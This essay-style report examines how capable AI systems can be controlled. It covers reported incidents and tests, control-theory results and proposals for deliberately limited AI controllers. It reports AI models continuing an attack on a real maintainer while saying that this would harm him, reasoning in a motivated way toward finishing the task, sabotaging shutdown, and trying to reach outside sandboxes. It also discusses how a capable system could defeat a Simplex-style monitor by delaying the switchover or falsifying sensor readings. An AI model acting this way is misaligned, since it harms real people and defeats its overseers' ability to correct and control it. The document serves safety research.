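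These problems leave the improvement after Mythos 5 unexplained. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests caused it. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. That seems the right conclusion from their test, because awareness of tests rose over the same generations in which attacks fell.

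The 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio prepares for governments, called it unclear whether more capable systems would be easier or harder to control. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the 2026 edition found that fabricated answers have become less common, but that some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the report's conclusion that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct". These findings don't settle the 2024 question, since a system could become easier to control and harder to test at the same time, but they do mean that the evidence needed to settle it is getting harder to collect.

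One remedy is to rely less on behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

### What models said about harm and what they did

Another way to forecast a model's behaviour is to ask it about the case in advance. Järviniemi and colleagues tested how well this would have worked in the July incident. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They either let the model carry on, using simulated tools, or asked it about the situation directly.

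After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Five other models also often continued in situations where they said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm real people. Of the seven models compared, only Opus 5.5 did not.

The size of this gap between models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Mythos 5 showed the mismatch however they asked, so its answers would have been a very poor forecast of its actions.

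When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 runs, though it continued in the other 3, which is alarming. The instruction affected its actions more than the sixteen earlier pieces of information about who would be hurt, which had changed only what it said.

Mythos 5 also made many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although it was released that year. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" because the model seems to reach whichever conclusion would let it finish its task in an acceptable way. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

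Mythos 5's errors were thus systematic, and someone who knew of the pattern could have predicted their direction. If the researchers are right, the motive behind them was the ordinary one of finishing the assigned task. They suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusions help them finish, but they say their evidence for this is indirect.

Predictable errors can still be hard to catch. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

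### Resistance to shutdown

Tests of whether models allow shutdown show how easily an observer can infer the wrong motive from an action. Schlatter and co-authors gave models a series of problems to solve and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown and kept working. This looks like self-preservation, a standard example of instrumental convergence.

But the models had two instructions that could conflict, and nobody had told them which took priority. Graham and colleagues describe how Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the instructions to say that complying with shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The resistance largely disappeared. Most of the models therefore behaved as expected if they were trying to follow their instructions and had originally read them as putting the task first. If they had a firm goal of staying on, they should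 have kept resisting, since the new wording did not make shutdown any less final.

A model that resists shutdown might want to keep running, or it might have misunderstood its instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this by making the instructions clearer, and the models then complied. This is good evidence against a general drive for survival in the models they tested, but weaker evidence about future models. A model that did want to stay on, and recognised the test, would have a reason to comply when the instructions were clear and the testers were watching.

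The result is also only partly reassuring, because people often give unclear instructions. An operator who needs to stop a machine cares little whether it resists because it wants to survive or because it misread an instruction. But the reason matters for predicting when the machine will resist and for preventing it.

Clear instructions reduced misuse in Siren too. 杨 reports that attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when models were told what kind of sandbox they were in, what they could reach, and that they should stop and report if they lacked permission. When Anthropic combined such instructions with a tool for reporting faults and a check on actions before they ran, misuse fell to 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5. In these tests, the wording of a task often predicted behavior better than the capability of the model did.

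### How often models misbehave and how much it matters

Serious incidents still appear to be rare. After finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it reported four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. In all four, the model's instructions had wrongly described its environment as a simulation without internet access. The count depends on how good the search was, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

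The danger can grow even if misbehaviour becomes rarer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, and says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood. But Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier. In Siren, misuse fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 1.6% for the worst of the newest models, a factor of about 16. If the average failure also became 16 times as damaging, the expected harm would be the same as before.

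Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* makes a similar distinction, but expects both parts of the risk to grow. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, gives three reasons:

- Models that can do more reasoning out of sight are more likely to become "egregiously misaligned", meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them.
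- People will use more capable models more widely, with more access and less supervision.
- More capable models are better at sabotage, at escaping control, and at gaining power if they do escape.

Only the first reason concerns motives. The other two would apply even if the chance of a bad motive stayed the same, just as an unknown goal matters more in a strong chess player than in a weak one.

Redwood and Anthropic disagree less than it may seem. Anthropic's claim covers failures in general, most of which don't involve a plan against the developer. Redwood is concerned with a rarer and worse kind, which Anthropic's figures on sandbox misuse were not designed to measure. The first reason also depends on how models are built. Redwood thinks the risk is substantially lower if models continue to reason in text that people can read, so AISI's findings about weakening oversight are more worrying.

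Redwood also estimates how quickly the danger grows as AI becomes more capable, though it stresses that its numbers are guesses. It puts the risk from AI that could make AI research three times as fast, without special precautions, at about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. This rises to 5% for AI that could make research ten times as fast, and to 25% for AI only just able to automate the research fully. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI research at Anthropic is already running about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times. If Redwood and METR mean the same thing by these multiples, the most capable models are approaching the lowest of Redwood's three levels.

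Redwood expects egregious misalignment to become plausible well before the total risk is large, because early models of this kind would have little power to do harm. It therefore sees a use for tests of whether a model is capable of such deception. These tests could identify weaker models that people can trust to help control stronger ones. That trust would rest on what the weaker model cannot do, much like GPT-5.5's clean score in AISI's scenarios, so people would have to recheck it whenever they gave the model better tools.

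## Control theory on simple controllers of complex systems

Engineers have long used simple devices to control far more complicated systems. A thermostat with a single switch keeps a house warm while people cook and open windows. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired condition, gives exact answers about when this can work. One of its best-known results rules out less than people often suppose, although it seems to exclude simple controllers for complex systems.

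### The law of requisite variety

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes regulation as a game played on a table. A disturbance determines the row, the regulator sees the row and chooses a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. The regulator succeeds if it can limit the outcomes to a few acceptable ones. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always gives the same response gets a different outcome from every disturbance.

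Suppose there are 10 kinds of disturbance and 2 responses. Each outcome can appear at most twice in the table, once in each column. The regulator has to accept one cell from each of the 10 rows, so it ends up with at least 10/2 = 5 different outcomes. Measured in logarithms, the general rule is

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

The law of requisite variety seems to leave little hope for a limited controller of a complex system. Ashby applied it to dictators, and suggested that Hitler, despite his supposedly total control over Germany, had only one man's capacity to regulate it. He added that only the future could test this.

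The assumption about columns does most of the work, and a thermostat breaks it. Suppose that five of the ten disturbances cool the room and five warm it:

| Disturbance | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Any of five that cool the room | Right temperature | Too cold |
| Any of five that warm the room | Too hot | Right temperature |

Each outcome now appears five times in its column. Ashby also covered the case where outcomes can repeat k times in a column. The minimum number of outcomes is then the number of disturbances divided by the product of k and the number of responses, which here is 10/(5 × 2) = 1. Two responses are therefore enough to get the right temperature every time. A thermostat needs variety only in what affects the temperature, however complicated the rest of the house is.

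Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium looking for food, which can only speed up or slow down its random movements but copes with many kinds of danger and opportunity. Dewhurst's *The Status of Requisite Variety* (1991) called the law a "limited tautology" that could lead designers to overlook effective controllers. Ashby might have accepted part of this criticism, since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment and is only about how one can arrange a table. It is still useful to ask how many ways the guarded quantity can go wrong, and whether the controller has a response to each. Engineers can answer both questions for the temperature of a boiler, but probably not for the welfare of a country.

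A controller must also respond in time. Ashby pointed out that when someone puts a cold flask into a water bath, the thermostat reacts only once the water has started to cool. Such a regulator can never be perfect, because the better it holds the temperature steady, the less information the temperature carries about the disturbance. It works because small errors are harmless and give warning of large ones. It is therefore a poor choice where the first error might be catastrophic.

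### Whether a good regulator needs a model

A controller may also need to represent the system it governs. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that it must. Taken literally, the title implies that only a complex controller can govern a complex system well.

Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. If a regulator chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes in some state of the system, it is not the best possible regulator, because it could make the outcomes less varied by favouring the action whose outcome is already more common. All the actions that a best regulator might take in a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them. This leaves a fixed rule that assigns one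 action to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

The rule "heater on when cold, off when warm" is a model of a house by this definition. The theorem also covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and Conant and Ashby acknowledge that others may do equally well while being needlessly complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the researcher John Wentworth calls their claim "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's structure from information about it, and he offers a repaired theorem with extra conditions. A commenter on the essay adds that a steady outcome need not be a good one. If a city's streets tend to fill with rubbish, a regulator can achieve a very steady outcome by doing nothing.

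Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. They define a good regulator as an agent for which there is some set of acceptable states that it and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. These beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer can interpret a doorstop as having a single, unchanging belief that all is well. A detective who rules out suspects one by one has a model in a much richer sense. Virgo and colleagues conclude that designers don't need to start by building a model.

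The need for a real model grows with the length of the plans a task requires. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that can achieve many different goals, each with up to n steps. Suppose an agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. Then anyone who can observe its choices can work out the probability P that a given action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

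√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is ½ and δ is 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.75 for two-step goals, so the observer learns nothing from the bound. For 101-step goals, the error is at most 0.075. An agent that performs well at such long tasks must therefore contain a fairly accurate model of its world, even if no one built one in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything around them.

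Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at achieving immediate results even if its choices reveal no model of the world. So a limited controller can be very simple if it only has to correct whatever is wrong now, but its builders can't keep it ignorant of the world if it has to carry out long and varied plans.

### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

A good model can be hazardous if a controller depends on it being exact. In 1978 the engineer John Doyle showed this for linear-quadratic-Gaussian controllers, a standard class. These controllers estimate a system's state from noisy measurements, then choose the actions that minimise a weighted sum of error and effort. If the designer's equations are exactly right, no other controller does better by that measure.

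The equations describing a system are never exactly right, so engineers want a margin for error. Other researchers had proved that a version of these controllers that measures the whole state directly always has a generous margin. Doyle showed that no margin is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state.

His counterexample has only two state variables. Suppose that the motor acting on the system is m times as strong as the controller assumes. The system can be stable only if

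m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Here q is the weight the designer puts on errors, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances. If both are 1, a motor 6% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. If both are 100, a motor 0.7% stronger is enough, and raising q and σ further makes the margin arbitrarily small.

Many controllers of this class have good margins, but Doyle advised testing each design. He also thought designers might gain robustness by making the estimates slightly less than optimal. His result shows that the best controller on paper may be dangerous in practice, which is a good reason to keep a cruder one in reserve. It doesn't show that simple controllers are safer, since a designer can tune those badly too.

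### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a design he called Simplex in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". A simple controller stands by while a complex one does the work, and takes over if the complex one is about to cause trouble. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, explains that the combination has the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

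Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. Suppose they also have a fast program that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, remove or alter items, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, they use bubble sort instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need 499,500. The system always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would still be true if a person replaced the fast program.

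This kind of check doesn't always work for a machine that moves, because nobody may know whether a particular command is right. Sha's solution is a monitor that checks what state the command would put the machine in. The monitor rejects the command if it might make the machine unstable and otherwise accepts it. His main real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, sophisticated controller for normal flight and a secondary controller based on the 747's control rules, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The new controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

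Engineers now use the same design to contain neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes safe controllers that may do little more than stop a machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise stresses that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, and need not be able to do the complex controller's job.

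The hard part is knowing when to switch to the simple controller. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is certain to bring the system back. If engineers overestimate this region, the switch may come too late. If they underestimate it, the simple controller interrupts unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduced these interruptions by preparing several safe controllers in advance and calculating the region for the current conditions while the machine runs. They tested the method on a wheeled robot steered by a neural network that had learned by imitation. The monitor kept the robot safe, and its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

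### A worked example

Suppose that x measures how far a machine leans from upright, and that its lean changes at the rate

x′ = x + u

The further the machine leans, the faster it falls, like a broom balanced on a hand. The controller's push, u, can be anything from −1 to 1.

If x is greater than 1, even the hardest push back, u = −1, leaves x′ above zero, so the machine keeps falling. If x is exactly 1, the controller can stop the fall but can't reverse it. The machine can recover only while x is strictly between −1 and 1.

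A very simple controller can recover from all of those states. It pushes back with a force equal to twice the lean, u = −2x, up to the limit of 1. If the machine starts at 0.9, the controller pushes at full force until the lean falls to 0.5, then eases off as the machine comes upright. A superintelligent controller with the same motor would also fail in every state where this one fails.

Now suppose that a complex controller is in charge and pushes outward at full force, and that switching to the simple one takes time t. From a starting lean of x₀, the lean when the simple controller takes over is

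(x₀ + 1)eᵗ − 1

This has to be below 1, so the switch must begin while x is below 2e⁻ᵗ − 1:

| Time the switch takes | The switch must begin while x is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| ln 2 (about 0.69) | 0 |

If the switch takes ln 2 or longer, it may come too late even for a machine that was upright when the switch began, so the complex controller should not run at all.

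The calculation doesn't depend on why the complex controller pushes outward, whether because of a bug or because falling over would serve its goal. Engineers don't need to predict its motives if they know the limits of what it can do and can act fast enough. This is control theory's best argument for limited controllers, because it holds even if greater intelligence makes motives unpredictable.

The argument holds only if the engineers' equation describes the machine correctly. Suppose the machine actually falls a little faster, with x′ = 1.2x + u. Recovery is then possible only below 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If the monitor still waits until 0.81 and the switch takes 0.1, the lean will have reached about 1.02 by the time the simple controller takes over, and the machine will fall even though the controller's rule hasn't changed.

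### The Löbian obstacle

A controller that has to run for a very long time will eventually need a replacement. If it designs its own successors, it needs some way to decide which are safe, and proof may seem the most reliable. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with relying on proof alone, which they called the Löbian obstacle after the logician Martin Löb. It arises in these steps:

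1. A controller acts only if it can prove that the action is safe, using a proof system T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same policy with the same system T. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs a general reason to approve it.
3. The obvious reason is that the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, and that whatever T proves is true.
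4. To use this reason, the controller must prove within T that, for any statement X, if T proves X then X is true.
5. Löb showed in 1955 that if T can prove this about a particular X, then T can also prove X itself.
6. So if T could prove it about every X, T could prove anything, including that 0 = 1, and its proofs of safety would be worthless.

If engineers add to T the axiom that whatever T proves is true, a controller that uses the enlarged system can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor can approve only successors that use systems weaker than T. A controller that starts three levels above the weakest acceptable system could therefore have only three generations of successors.

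A weaker proof system doesn't make a successor less capable overall. The successor might plan faster and know more than its predecessor while accepting fewer axioms. The obstacle is therefore not a reason to make each controller less intelligent than the last.

Later work relaxed the restriction in two ways. Benya Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of ever weaker proof systems, each able to prove the next free of contradictions, so a line of successors can continue indefinitely. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, which replaces proof with probabilities for mathematical statements and improves them over time. Its current probabilities give weight to its later ones in roughly the way that trust requires. The method needs far too much computation for practical use, but it shows that a reasoner can rely on its future judgement without first proving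 that judgement sound.

Builders of a limited controller can also avoid the problem by not letting it choose its successors. Engineers can instead check each replacement using assumptions and tests that the controller doesn't have, but this works only as long as there are engineers to do it.

### Systems that anticipate their controller

Ordinary machinery doesn't anticipate its controller, so problems such as wind gusts and worn bearings aren't timed to coincide with an autopilot switchover or concealed from sensors. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works despite every fault on an agreed list. A sufficiently capable system, however, could look for something the list leaves out.

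In the worked example, the complex controller already pushes as hard as it can in the worst direction, so malice alone would not make it more dangerous. It would be much more dangerous if it could make one of the engineers' assumptions false. If it could lengthen the switch from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, a monitor that still waited until 0.81 would act too late. False readings of x would have the same effect. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* addresses part of this problem by running the trusted software in a separate, secure environment on the same processor. This protects the monitor from tampering but can't correct an incomplete equation.

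In another of Sha's examples, the governed component is a person, who does have plans. After surgery, a patient can press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to stay safe whatever the patient does. Engineers can guarantee how much morphine the pump delivers but not how much the patient takes, because a determined patient might persuade a visitor to bring more.

Good performance against accidents is also weak evidence of good performance against a system that plans to get past the safeguards. If a monitor fails in one state out of every million and disturbances are random, the machine will hardly ever reach that state, and years of safe running may be an accurate guide to the risk. A system that knew about the state and had a reason to reach it could steer the machine there directly. AI designs that borrow from Simplex therefore need a reliable simple controller, and their builders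 also have to know every way the stronger system can affect what they are guarding. Nobody has written equations that describe those effects for a system that can talk to people.

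## Proposals for deliberately limited AI controllers

Engineers have no such equations for advanced AI, so people who want AI to help control AI have mostly tried to make the controller safe by limiting it. They disagree about what to limit. The options include its general ability, knowledge, autonomy and strength of optimisation (how hard it searches for the best way to achieve its goal).

### A guardian somewhat above human level

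The most ambitious proposal is the AI Nanny. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that technology is making it easier for small groups to do great damage, that nobody can stop its advance, and that nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI safely. He therefore suggested building a mildly superhuman AI to keep the world safe while people work on that last problem.

The "mildly" superhuman system Goertzel imagined would perhaps be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), his later paper on the idea, also considers a version that would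 hold back vastly superhuman AI forever.

To keep the Nanny's motives stable, Goertzel would program it with strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. When asked why it wouldn't become a selfish dictator, he replied that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI designed to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. His reply resembles the argument that a realistic agent protects its goals, and it helps only if the goals were right to begin with.

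In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised the most serious objection, that making a Nanny safe might require solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. In response to a similar complaint, Goertzel said that the hardest of those problems is keeping an AI's goals intact while it radically redesigns itself, and that the Nanny wouldn't redesign itself that way.

That is a fair answer about goals changing, but it doesn't explain how to specify them. One of the Nanny's goals is to avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would therefore have to predict what billions of people would think of a plan they had never heard of. Goertzel admits that nobody can state such goals precisely. As a safeguard, he adds the goal of staying open to suggestions that the Nanny has misunderstood its other goals, but he concedes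 that it might misunderstand this one too. He defends the Nanny only as less dangerous than the alternatives.

### Making a system less intelligent on purpose

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed a simpler method that he called stunting, in which builders run an AI on slow hardware, give it little memory or keep information from it. He thought a lightly stunted system might still be clever enough to find a way around its limits, while a heavily stunted one would be just another piece of unintelligent software.

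In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed specific limits to keep a general AI no more capable than an average person. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12, and a system that could store all of it would have access to most human knowledge. They would also limit its short-term memory to two or three items and make it take longer to choose when there are more possible answers, as people do.

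Developers of current AI exceeded any such limit long ago. Arvan attributes 1.75 trillion adjustable numbers to ChatGPT. At one byte each, they would take up 1,750 gigabytes, which is 175 times the 10-gigabyte maximum. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that building a general intelligence under such heavy constraints may be impossible.

Their more unusual suggestion is to give the AI human biases. For example, people tend to underestimate how long their plans will take. An AI with the same bias might fail in an attempt to seize power, but it would presumably also make mistakes in useful work, such as scheduling maintenance at a power station. A more promising bias is the spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others are watching them. An AI that always thought someone was watching would behave much the same in tests as in ordinary use, so its test results would be easier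 to trust.

Limiting hardware is an unreliable way to limit intelligence. Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that evolution may not have made the brain efficient, so an AI could perform fewer operations per second than a person and still think better. It might also buy more computing power online or rewrite its own code. They suggest forbidding the AI to change its code, or encrypting the code, but worry that this could make the AI harder for people to correct.

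They also argue that the AI couldn't talk people into removing its limits, because it would be no more intelligent than a human. This is the weakest step in their argument, since fraudsters with only human intelligence deceive people every day.

### Limiting what a system knows

A system can be very good at learning and still know little. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, starts with a powerful AI whose workings nobody understands, and proposes three steps:

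1. Developers use the AI to produce the smallest program that can still learn as well as the original. Vocabulary, history and detailed plans for acting in the world all take up space, and a learner doesn't need them, so this step tends to strip them out.
2. They teach copies of the small program only what one job requires, such as the aerodynamics and materials science needed to design an aircraft.
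3. They restart each copy from a saved version after every task, so that it doesn't accumulate other knowledge along the way.

The resulting system would have a stable motive mainly because it couldn't store another one. A plan to deceive a particular company must contain facts about that company, and the aircraft-design system wouldn't have any.

The original AI might hide a plan inside a part that the learner does need. Drexler replies that the shrinking process could replace that part with a simpler one that does the same job, and that nobody has to understand unnecessary complexity to discard it. He is less confident about two other difficulties. Judging what a capable learner could infer from scraps of everyday information can be extremely hard, and several safe specialists could combine into a dangerous system.

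An AI that designs aircraft can work without knowledge of politics or psychology, but a controller that supervises other AI systems has to know what people would regard as harmful, so it needs much of the knowledge that Drexler wants to leave out.

### Settling for less than the best

Designers can limit how hard a system pursues its goal instead of limiting what it knows. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, a design by the researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, by how well they serve the goal, then picks one at random from the top few per cent.

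Suppose a hospital wants to shorten its waiting list. Its AI considers 1,000 proposals of the kind that hospital managers make and ranks them by how short the list would become. The proposal that ranks first is to delete patients' names from the list.

| How the AI chooses | Chance that it deletes the names |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 proposals | 1 in 1,000 |
| At random from the best 100 (a 10% quantilizer) | 1 in 100 |
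| The highest-ranked proposal | Certain |

The quantilizer gets most of the benefit of the ranking, and is only ten times as likely to choose the disastrous proposal as someone picking blindly. This is true in general. If a quantilizer picks from the top fraction q of actions, it takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the ordinary distribution does. If no action has a negative cost, it follows that

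expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

The factor is 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee does better.

The guarantee holds even if nobody foresaw the harmful action or noticed that the length of the list was a poor proxy for patients' health. It only requires ordinary behaviour to be fairly safe. Of the designs discussed here, this one addresses the problem of unforeseen proxies most directly.

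One objection is that a system designed to accept a good result might achieve it by building a second AI that looks for the best one. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if doing so is bizarre by the standards of ordinary behaviour. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2015 because office workers routinely delegate jobs to AI agents, and an up-to-date record of ordinary actions would include many examples.

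A long-running controller has a further difficulty because it makes many choices. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a disaster takes three unusual steps and the controller quantilizes each step separately, each step can become 10 times as likely, and the disaster 10³ = 1,000 times as likely. The controller could limit the factor to 10 by quantilizing over whole sequences of actions. But good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a long sequence, so the top tenth of sequences are only slightly better than average. For 100 independent choices, the improvement per choice would be about a tenth of that for a single choice.

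Nobody has a standard method for building a quantilizer either. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one of the researchers behind a proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Predictors and tools instead of agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing an AI's agency without limiting its intelligence. The proposed "Scientist AI" has two parts. One produces theories that might explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system doesn't try to bring about any outcome. Bengio has since founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop it.

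A Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for a separate AI agent. When the agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause various harms, and the combined system blocks it if the risk is too high. The acceptable risk has to depend on how many actions the agents take. If the guardrail allows any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and the agents take ten million actions a day, there could be ten serious harms a day.

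Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep a forecasting system from developing unintended goals. A forecaster that learned from the effects of its own forecasts might begin to steer events, for example by publishing election predictions that change how people vote. They would therefore train the system on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, and ask it to predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence.

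They also expect the Scientist AI to become safer as developers give it more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computation should bring the system closer to that solution. If they are right, greater intelligence would make this system more predictable. But the claim is about the ideal end point of training, and a real network of any size might fall short of it in unanticipated ways.

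In practice, people can easily turn a good predictor into an agent. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to make them rich, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. This loop would pursue a goal even though the predictor itself has none. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the Scientist AI could withhold answers that would influence the world in unethical ways. This check would work if the system's owners run it responsibly, but not if someone steals a copy and removes the check.

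Aguirre proposes a law that would let companies build AI tools with one or two of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, but not all three. The motives of such a tool matter less because it either can't act alone, can't act outside its field or isn't clever enough to do great harm. He expects these tools to deliver most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science.

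Autonomy, however, is easy to add to a system that already has the other two properties, because a few lines of ordinary software can feed a model's answers back to it and carry out its instructions. To address this, Aguirre proposes limiting the computing power that anyone may use to train or run AI. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, which means they would pay even if they weren't careless. Builders of more limited systems would have some protection from that liability.

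### Ranking control above capability

In November 2025, Microsoft set up a team to develop superintelligence and promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). In September 2026, the company published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal, a technology news site for educators, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task.

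Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) lists some of the code's main requirements: Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure.

The rule about failure could discourage motivated reasoning like Mythos 5's. If trainers marked every rule-breaking success as a failure, a model would gain less from such reasoning. But trainers would have to notice the violations, and a model could learn to avoid only the ones they noticed.

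The code's main weakness is that writing down a priority doesn't make a model adopt it. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. Explicit rules help, as they did with Mythos 5, but a controller that broke its most important rule as often as that model did would be unacceptable.

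### Surprises and outside help

A controller that is too limited to handle a surprise needs help from someone more capable. Under Microsoft's code, a model should fail a task rather than break a rule, leaving a person to finish the task or abandon it. A Scientist AI could report that it was very unsure about an action, and a cautious operator would then block the action. Blocking an email is fine, but blocking an agent's actions halfway through landing an aircraft is dangerous unless a simple backup controller, of the kind Sha recommends, can take over.

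Quantilizers have trouble in situations that nobody has faced before, because there is no record of ordinary actions to choose from and the closest available record may contain nothing that works. For example, a hospital's usual responses to a busy winter wouldn't have been much use in the first weeks of a new pandemic.

Outside help also takes time and staff. Suppose a company runs 1,000 limited controllers and each asks for help once a day. If an expert needs half an hour per request, the company needs 500 hours of expert work a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Its managers would be tempted to let the controllers ask less often. Help may not be available at all on a mission like that of Watts's starship.

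Relying on experts for help also creates a security risk. If a controller accepts instructions from experts when it is confused, anyone who can confuse it and then pose as an expert can fool it. To tell real experts from impostors, the controller would need some of the judgement that its builders left out.

### Competition and upgrades

Limits usually make a system less useful, so competitors have a reason to remove them. Aguirre notes that companies hope to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion in annual economic output by automating work, and that governments fear a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. Drexler assumed that people would exploit superintelligence widely once it existed, and looked for safer ways to use it.

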